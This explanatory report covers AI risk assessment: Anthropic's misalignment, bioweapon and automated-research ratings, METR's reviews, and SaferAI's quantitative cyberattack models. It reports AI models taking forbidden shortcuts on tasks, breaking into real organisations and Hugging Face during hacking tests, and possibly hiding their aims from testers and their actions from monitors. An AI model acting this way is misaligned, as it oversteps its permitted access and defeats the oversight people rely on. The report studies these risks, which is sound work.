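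In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 might take harmful actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but "not fully negligible", and published reviews by an internal team and by METR alongside the report. Anthropic released its first full Risk Report in February 2026, widening the question to several kinds of catastrophic risk.

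Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misalignment have risen since then:

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | Very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Low |

In the April update, Anthropic also admitted to errors. It considered them harmless for a model of that ability, but they showed a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. Anthropic said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep the risk low.

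### The August report's argument on misalignment

The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Its three main subjects are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways, so even a sound argument that the risk is low in all three areas would not show that the total risk is low.

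Anthropic worked out the misalignment argument most formally. It rests on four claims:

- The models have limited ability to do serious harm covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has low expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely.
- Safeguards partly mitigate the harm that remains.

The second claim, according to a news story carried by the brokerage Webull, is that Anthropic has observed models taking misaligned actions while trying to complete difficult tasks. As an invented example, suppose models carry out a million long tasks and take a forbidden shortcut in one of every 10,000. If each of those 100 shortcuts had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 percent. A behaviour rare enough to be missed in testing can therefore still matter when a company runs very large numbers of agents.

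The third claim is about a model with hidden harmful aims. Testing can make this less likely but can't directly rule it out, since a model that hides its aims well would pass the tests. The first claim helps here because, if models can't carry out long, complicated plans without people noticing, a hidden aim is less dangerous and a model is less likely to have kept one hidden so far.

Anthropic's fourth claim relies on monitoring what the models do and limiting what they can access. These measures lower the risk only as far as they work against a model that is trying to get past them. METR's *Updates* page reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security in March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, which supports the qualifier "partly" in the claim.

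The probabilities for hidden misalignment are multiplied together, as they are for Carlsmith's premises, and the risk from known misalignment is added to the product. The invented numbers below show how that product can change when a developer moves to a more capable model.

| | Earlier model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hidden misalignment | 1% | 2% |
| Able to do catastrophic harm covertly, if misaligned | 10% | 50% |
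| Safeguards fail, if it tries | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.75% |

The total rises fifteenfold, although no single number rises more than fivefold. All three numbers rise together because they depend on the model's ability to act covertly. A model that is better at this is also better at hiding its aims from testers and its actions from monitors. The argument's four claims are therefore less independent than they appear, and the argument can weaken quickly.

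Words like "unlikely" make it harder to see how risks combine. If "unlikely" means at most 10 percent, two independent unlikely conditions have at most a 1 percent chance of both being true. If a reader takes the word to mean up to 30 percent, that limit rises to 9 percent. But when any one of twenty independent events would be enough for a catastrophe, and each is "very unlikely", at 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe is 18 percent. A risk report therefore has to give a range of probabilities for each term and specify whether all the conditions must hold or one is enough.

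Overall, Anthropic found that the risk from misalignment is low, up from very low in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks before the report, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during hacking tests that it had misconfigured. It at first told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin says Anthropic later walked back the letter.

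Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company can reasonably change its rating anyway, because incidents it failed to anticipate are evidence that its argument may have left something out, even if nobody can say which of the four claims is wrong. But if the rating can differ from what the argument supports, it partly reflects a general judgement that outsiders can't trace step by step.

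External review is meant to help with that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Under version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer. METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section on 20 October. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. If a reviewer agrees with the conclusion for its own reasons, such as its own tests of the models, that agreement is useful evidence about the risk. It is weaker support for Anthropic's method, which will have to give the right answer for later models too.

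### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds here. CB-1 concerns known kinds of weapons. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon, if the weapon could cause a catastrophe. The virus-coaching model described at the beginning would qualify. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do much more damage. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026, to better match the threat model it is worried about.

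Anthropic applies CB-1 safeguards to its strongest models. These are chiefly classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It has not found that any model reaches CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because a model can help a well-funded group do familiar things faster without helping it invent a new kind of weapon. The CB-2 judgment therefore depends heavily on the distinction between known and novel weapons.

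The most concrete new information in the August report was that the safeguard classifiers did not cover conversations with contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model protected by them, until April 2026. The Next Web puts the number of these conversations at 133 million and considers the gap more serious than the higher misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons because of the gap, though the rating did not rise above low.

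In a pure threshold framework, the contractor gap would have been a failure to comply, and the company would only have had to fix it. A risk estimate also has to include how much the gap added to the risk, which depends on who the contractors were. The extra risk may well have been small, because a few thousand people whom the company can identify are less likely than the general public to include someone who wants to make a weapon, and that person would also have had to notice that the filters were off. But Anthropic had been describing its safeguards for most of a year without knowing about the gap, which is a reason to treat any claim that a safeguard works as uncertain until somebody has checked that it is switched on.

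thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for disclosing problems that it could have kept to itself. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and did not expect to hear about them all. This matters for comparisons between developers, because a company that looks harder for its own failures, and publishes them, can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

### What counts as dramatic acceleration

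The last of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up the development of AI. Dangerous capabilities could then arrive faster than people can build safeguards, and a company might hand over research to systems it can't adequately check. Version 3.0 set the threshold at the point where AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that the threshold could be understood in two ways. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from bigger computers. If AI doubles what the researchers get done and nothing else changes, progress is only one and a half times as fast.

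The threshold is an early warning. Reaching it calls for additional safeguards, before anyone has shown that a catastrophe has become likely.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes how Anthropic handled the question in February. It points out that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, scoring too near the top for the tests to show how much further its ability went. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which METR did not think adequately supported the conclusion. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

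In August, Anthropic again found that its models did not meet the threshold. Research had become faster but not twice as fast. It rated the overall risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements.

A month later, Anthropic began publishing a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which records how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads": it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that no measured area had reached AL5.

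The index doesn't measure the quantity in the threshold. If Claude takes over the easy quarter of the work, progress may barely speed up, because people still have to do the hard parts. But Claude could help a great deal without leading any of the work, by making every researcher faster. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The index is better suited to showing a trend than to deciding whether the company has crossed the threshold.

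The same publication reported that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The share still matters to the threat model because faster AI research is less worrying if research on safeguards speeds up with it.

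### METR's two findings of 5 November

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It published the study on the same day as its review of the August Risk Report's section on automated research.

The study found that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a general index of capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, though METR saw signs that the models' fully autonomous contributions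 would soon matter more.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between this figure and 1.9 shows why Anthropic had to specify in version 3.1 which quantity it meant. It also shows that a staff survey can establish little about the threshold, since people can feel 12 times as productive at their own tasks while their company's models improve twice as fast.

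It is unclear whether an estimate of 1.9 crosses the policy's threshold of 2. The confidence interval comfortably includes 2. METR also compared recent progress with the period just before October 2025, while the policy refers to 2018–2024. If progress just before October 2025 was already 20 percent faster than in 2018–2024, a further increase of 1.9 times would make it almost 2.3 times as fast as in 2018–2024. However, the policy is about AI doubling the rate, and counting only AI's contribution would lower the estimate. If AI were responsible for, say, 60 percent of the measured increase, it would have raised the rate only about 1.5 times. An index score may also be an imperfect measure of "progress" in the policy's sense.

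In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but considered it plausible that the company had crossed the early-warning threshold. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that from her reading of the study and the policy, it looked as if the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed".

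METR's two conclusions are consistent because one is about how fast capabilities are growing and the other is about how likely a catastrophe is now. Doubled progress doesn't by itself give an AI system a harmful aim or remove the people who check its work. In the earlier invented example, the yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year. If technology moves twice as fast, the yearly risk is 0.4 percent after one year instead of 0.2, which most people would still call low. After four years it is 25.6 percent instead of 1.6. Crossing the threshold is therefore weak evidence about this year's risk, but it means that a rating of "low" is likely to stay true for a much shorter time.

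Timing can explain some of the disagreement between METR and Anthropic. The August report covered the period up to mid-July, while METR's study ran into the autumn and included three unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October. thezvi notes that estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's study, to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in the study itself. Anthropic's finding may have been correct for July but out of date by November. If so, a report every six months is too infrequent to keep up with changes in the speed-up.

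Anthropic has not conceded that it crossed the threshold. On 5 November its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside Anthropic, where the company stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy, and what new safety and security measures it will take.

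The policy leaves Anthropic free to change the threshold instead. thezvi expects Anthropic to modify any threshold that it crosses without harm. Changing a threshold could be sensible if experience shows that it was in the wrong place, but crossing an early-warning threshold without harm is no evidence that the warning was false, because the threshold is supposed to come before the harm. A better reason to move it would be new evidence about what still prevents faster research from leading to a catastrophe, such as proof that safety work is keeping pace.

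Outsiders would currently have trouble checking that evidence. Anthropic redacted a good deal of METR's study, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR is worried about.

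## Engineering risk models, worked through for AI-enabled cyberattacks

Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "low" and "very low", whereas older industries with catastrophic hazards often use numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American aviation rules. A failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nobody could confirm that figure by waiting for crashes, so engineers have to calculate it from the ways smaller things can fail.

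Work on AI risk borrows three tools from engineering. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forwards depending on whether each safety system works. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead into it, so new evidence about one can change the estimates for others. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a network suits an attack whose later stages depend on the earlier ones. But large networks are slow to compute, and experts struggle to supply all the probabilities these networks need.

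### Searching for hazards and grading them in bands

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this tradition in 2025 in a framework called Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI. Assessors first search for hazards by going through a list of the system's aspects in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools and access it has) and the parts of society it could harm. For each aspect, they ask how harm could come from the system being good or bad at something, how the aspect combines with others, and whether a harm depends on it.

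Assessors then trace pathways in both directions. In the virus example, an assessor would work forwards from the model's knowledge of laboratory methods, and backwards from deaths in a city to whatever about the model could have contributed. This should catch some routes that a single direction would miss.

The estimates are deliberately coarse. Assessors place the severity of each harm in a band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood in another. The bands span orders of magnitude, and a table combines them into one of ten risk levels. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the likelihood comes from a short chain:

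P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 90, 10 and 2 percent gives 0.18 percent, which falls in the band between one in 1,000 and one in 100. If misuse were three times as likely, the result would be 0.54 percent, which is in the same band. Assessors who use bands therefore don't have to argue over differences they can't measure, but the band may stay the same even when the risk triples.

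Jackson and colleagues, including Wisakanto, call the method "robust and defensible". Murray and colleagues are less sure it is practical, because such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### SaferAI's four factors

A team led by the research organisation SaferAI took the opposite approach, choosing a few scenarios and putting numbers on every part of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack in six steps:

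1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into factors that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers into a range of yearly losses.

The method is meant to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well, but the team has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. For each scenario it estimates a product:

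expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose 10 groups each attempt 20 cyberattacks a year, 5 percent of them succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. Then suppose AI slightly increases all four numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 13 | 1.3 | 20% |
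| Attempts per group | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 36% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 14% |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $37 million | 3.7 | |

No factor even doubles, yet the expected harm nearly quadruples. A developer that tested only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would find the 1.6 and miss the rest. (The last column follows the SaferAI team's way of dividing the credit, which for a product means comparing logarithms. The logarithm of 1.6 is 36 percent of the logarithm of 3.7.)

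The four factors cover several of the conditions needed for a capability to cause harm. The number of groups and attempts reflects how many people want to attack, and the probability of success reflects their skill and their victims' defences. But the risk model assumes that every attacker can use the AI without safeguards. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that determined attackers can currently get round the safeguards on most models, and they suggest adding a factor for access later. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since a group without access to the AI can still attack without it. If only a quarter of the groups in the example could get unrestricted access, the expected harm would be roughly $17 million.

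The model also leaves out any new defences victims might adopt in response, because the team expects attackers to take up AI faster than defenders do. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

### The world without AI

The team combined types of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, with types of target and types of attack, which gave 560 possible scenarios. It kept nine, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. The team measured all harm in dollars, even for attacks on power companies, where people could die.

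The most fully documented scenario is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment. The model has ten groups of about ten people, and each group makes 200 attempts a year on firms with 75 to 250 employees. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through all nine stages. The estimated chances are 60 percent for getting in, 50 percent for running the attackers' own code, 70 percent for gaining higher permissions, 65 percent for moving through the network and 80 percent for doing the final damage. The other four stages each succeed roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives an attempt a 6.4 percent chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average, mostly for recovery, so the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

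The team checked this against criminals' incomes. Scaling the groups' ransom income up to an estimated 3,000 people in the trade gives about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The two figures agree reasonably well, but the inputs are uncertain. One survey's average ransom is about four times another source's, so choosing a different source could have changed the result substantially.

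One expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether this works, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test covered only one person, but it suggests that a reviewer can catch large mistakes in the baseline. Reviewers can't check the uplift estimates in the same way, because these mostly concern things that haven't happened yet.

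### From a test score to an attacker's uplift

The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that people reported for rewards. BountyBench has no good measure of difficulty, so an AI model ranked the tasks and a human expert checked part of the ranking.

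For each factor, the experts answered the same question about a series of increasingly hard tasks. For example, if this task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, what chance would attackers with that system have of getting into a small firm's network? The answers give a curve from test score to factor. When a new model comes out, anyone can use its score to read an estimate of the factor off the curve without asking the experts again.

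Placing a real model on the curve is awkward because it may not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five of the flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, starting from the easiest. The team added those ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of an idealised system with different abilities from the real one.

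Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are also very weak. The estimated chance that a victim pays depends on Cybench scores, although the team says neither benchmark really fits ransom negotiations. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers what they want.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom supplied estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters and revised their numbers.

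Experts spent much of the discussion on whether a lack of technical skill limits criminals. Some thought AI could do the slow technical work and so allow many more attacks. Others replied that the hardest part of joining the ransomware trade is getting an established gang to accept you (one gang asked for a deposit of one bitcoin). They also said that a group making many more attempts risks attracting attention. If they are right, even a very capable model would add few new attackers.

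For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five invented security experts. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the one scenario that both humans and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together. In some cases, the increase in total risk calculated from the humans' estimates was more than ten times the increase calculated from Claude's.

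Nobody has the data to settle who is right. Some of the human estimates were odd too. One person gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. But eight of the nine results come from the estimator that gave much lower answers in the only comparison available, so those eight may well be too low.

### How the uncertainty carries through

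The team turned each expert's ranges into probability distributions. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gave a distribution of yearly losses.

Each draw in the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, so it keeps the correlations between that expert's answers, which the Analytica model of Carlsmith's premises left out. The simulation still doesn't model any link between the success rate of attacks and the number of attackers, although attacks that succeed more often should attract more attackers.

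The table gives the most likely values for small-firm ransomware. The two columns with AI are Claude's estimates.

| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
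| Doing the final damage | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |

Multiplying these values, along with the figures for ransoms and the remaining stages, gives yearly losses of about $100 million, $250 million and $560 million. These totals are only a rough guide, because Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values from several experts and factors is statistically unsound. In their simulation, the most likely total is $103 million with the AI of 2025 and $196 million with AI that masters both benchmarks. The similarity between that $103 million and the baseline of $102 million doesn't show that AI is harmless, because the baseline is a simple product, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of larger losses.

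With the AI of 2025, the middle 90 percent of simulated losses runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. With AI that masters both benchmarks, it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. These ranges are too wide to support a decision that depends on whether losses will double, and the team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

### Results for the nine scenarios

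With the AI of 2025, expected harm rose in seven scenarios and fell in two.

| Scenario | Expected harm | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur diverts a company's payments after a phishing email | Up, the most of the nine | Far more attacks |
| Small group steals data and demands money | Up | Far more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Small group steals passwords and sells them | Up | Some factors fell, but others outweighed them |
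| Criminal syndicate floods a service with traffic | Up | Some factors fell, but others outweighed them |
| Criminal syndicate uses ransomware on a small firm | Up | More groups took part |
| Criminal syndicate uses ransomware on a large firm | Down | Better chance of success, but lower ransoms |
| Leading cyber unit cuts power at a small utility | Up | Successful attacks rose more than at a large utility |
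| Leading cyber unit cuts power at a large utility | Up | Little help with difficult exploits |
| Top state unit spies on a weapons maker | Down | All four factors fell |

Moving from 2025 AI to AI that masters both benchmarks raised the expected harm further. The results did not clearly show that AI helps amateurs more than experts, or the reverse. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

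The two falls are probably not real, or at least not as large as they look. Claude's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But the team also noticed that Claude often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. That alone can lower an average. For quantities, the model calculates the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

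Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 3 and a range from 1 to 20. Its mean is 5.5. If Claude keeps the most likely value of 3 but gives a range from 2 to 5, the mean falls to 3.2.

The phishing scenario, which shows the largest increase, depends heavily on deceiving people, and neither benchmark measures that ability. Claude based its answer on existing models' ability to write personal emails and gather information about their targets. That reasoning is sensible, but it makes little use of the test scores that are supposed to determine the risk model's estimates.

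Another finding is partly a result of the study's design. The team reports that five stages of an attack contribute most to the higher chance of success, the same five in the small-firm table above. In that scenario, those were the only technical stages that the experts re-estimated for attackers with AI, so the other technical stages couldn't have shown any effect.

### What a model fitted to 2025 can still tell us

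The inputs were already becoming outdated when the report came out. GPT-4o solved about one in eight Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about one in five in February 2025. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving more than half of the tasks its developer ran. The team also suspected its BountyBench figure was too low, because nobody had added newer models to the public rankings.

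Advances in AI have since made at least two of the reasons behind the estimates out of date. Experts in the workshop argued that AI wouldn't help attackers gain higher permissions more often unless it could find unknown flaws. Claude estimated a small effect on large utilities because AI couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra could find unknown flaws and build sophisticated attacks from them. The "best AI of October 2025" column therefore no longer describes the best AI, though criminals may not have Astra's abilities because OpenAI restricts them.

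The last column is probably a better guide now, but the curve ends there. Once a model solves every task, a better model gets the same score and the same risk estimate. To extend the curve, the team would need harder tests and new expert estimates. Murray and colleagues say one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work by people who know both AI and the relevant field, and few people do. The baseline also goes out of date. The average payment to affiliates of LockBit, once the most active ransomware gang, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025.

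The model's structure has held up better than its numbers. In the model, an attack on a small firm succeeds 6.4 percent of the time without AI. Perfect AI help at every stage could raise that to at most 100 percent, about a 16-fold increase, and perfect help with gaining access alone would multiply the harm by no more than 1.7. The number of attackers and the number of attempts have no such ceiling. As AI gets better at the technical stages, further growth in harm must come increasingly from those two factors and from the damage per attack. The human experts disagreed most about these three quantities, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Better hacking tests would do little to narrow it, since much of it is about how criminals behave.

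### Whether benchmarks are evidence at all

Solving a puzzle in a test environment is very different from breaking into a company that is defending itself, so a critic could reject the whole mapping from scores to uplift. Murray and colleagues accept that no objective data connects scores to uplift. They would prefer trials that compare attackers with and without AI, but such trials are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with state spies. Trials also measure only existing systems, while a curve relating scores to uplift can be used to make estimates for future ones.

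Jackson and colleagues, reporting in September 2026 on a workshop of 22 experts, reply more broadly that a Bayesian network doesn't have to rely on benchmarks. It can also take in the results of test attacks and real incidents, and its estimates can change as these arrive. They argue that progress will also depend on independent evaluation, rules about who may see which details, and institutions that keep the risk models up to date. They present this as an agenda and say they don't try to resolve the questions they raise. Murray and three of his SaferAI colleagues are among the co-authors, so the report is not an outside assessment of SaferAI's method.

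Data on real losses can expose large errors in the model, but smaller ones are hard to detect. Murray and his colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, that would count strongly against it. But in one series of industry surveys, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in a year, and a later edition reported that it had halved. Swings of that size would hide a doubling caused by AI, so losses can't yet show whether the uplift from the AI of 2025 was closer to a factor of two or four.

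### Scenarios that nobody listed

Engineers often add a "leak" to a Bayesian network to represent the small probability that the harm happens by a route the network leaves out. If the known routes together have a 2 percent chance of causing the harm and the leak is 1 percent, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3 percent. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they haven't covered every path. They also say that their selection tends to miss new kinds of scenario, such as an AI agent that is itself the attacker. They consider this tolerable because such cases would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

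Within that time, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No criminal group had chosen the target, and none of the nine scenarios describes anything like this attack. One incident shows that unlisted scenarios account for some of the losses, but not that they account for a large share. Multiplying the number of malicious actors by their attempts leaves out attacks that no person intended, and the formula has no term for the AI system's propensity to carry them out. Jackson and colleagues see the same gap in older methods for estimating cyber risk, whose designers had human attackers in mind.

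Wisakanto's search through a system's aspects should find more of these cases than a list based on past attacks, but somebody still has to imagine each pathway. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make this the central problem of *Dark Speculation*. They argue that estimating AI risk is harder than assigning probabilities to known events, because nobody can list the events in the first place. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only the historical record estimates the first group and implicitly treats the other two as impossible.

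Their remedy is to have one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The teams repeat the exercise regularly to gradually reduce the number of events that no one has imagined.

American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. A federal programme described a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, with a given wind. It required insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had ever happened, but the scenario was detailed enough for insurers to make the calculation.

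Insurers combine such estimates in a loss model. In the basic version that Carpenter and colleagues start from, the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the random number of events by that time and each Z is the random cost of one event. If the events arrive at a steady average rate, the expected yearly loss is that rate times the average cost. SaferAI's formula gives the same thing, since actors × attempts × probability of success is the expected number of successful attacks a year. In the invented example without AI, that is 10 attacks at an average of $1 million each.

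The insurers' version also describes how losses vary around the average, which expected losses alone don't show. Those 10 attacks have an expected loss of $10 million a year, and so does a disaster that has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. But the attacks are a regular expense, while the disaster would cost nothing in almost every year and far exceed the billion-dollar threshold in California's law if it happened.

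This limits how far SaferAI's results apply to catastrophe. Ransomware attacks on small firms don't amount to a single billion-dollar incident, however many there are. The attack on a large utility, which would leave about a million customers without power and cost billions, is much closer to the kind of incident the law is meant to cover. SaferAI's ranges show how unsure the estimators are about the average loss, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

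Even a good model of extreme losses might not be enough. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They think such guarantees are largely out of reach for AI because developers can't yet prove how a trained model will behave.

Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because describing a disaster step by step may show that it requires several unlikely events. That could work, but detail can also mislead. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a less detailed version of it, even though adding detail can't make a story more likely. This is a good reason to separate the writers from the underwriters, which Carpenter and colleagues also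 support with a mathematical model.

The terrorism precedent, however, covers only half of the proposal. Insurers had to estimate what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it was. An underwriter can estimate the cost of an evacuated city centre from property values and payrolls. But no such records exist for the chance that an AI system sets off a disaster of a kind that has never happened, so the underwriter would have to rely on the same sort of expert judgement as everyone else.

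## Expert forecasts that depend on what AI can do

Most surveys about AI risk ask experts for a probability when there are no records to base it on. A single answer also combines judgements about how capable AI will be by some date, how dangerous it would be at that level, and how well people would respond. An expert who expects very capable AI soon but trusts the safeguards may give the same number as one who expects it in 2060 and fears a catastrophe. Researchers can separate these judgements by asking experts to estimate the risk assuming AI has reached a stated ability.

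### The biological risk study

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

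| What the experts assumed | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

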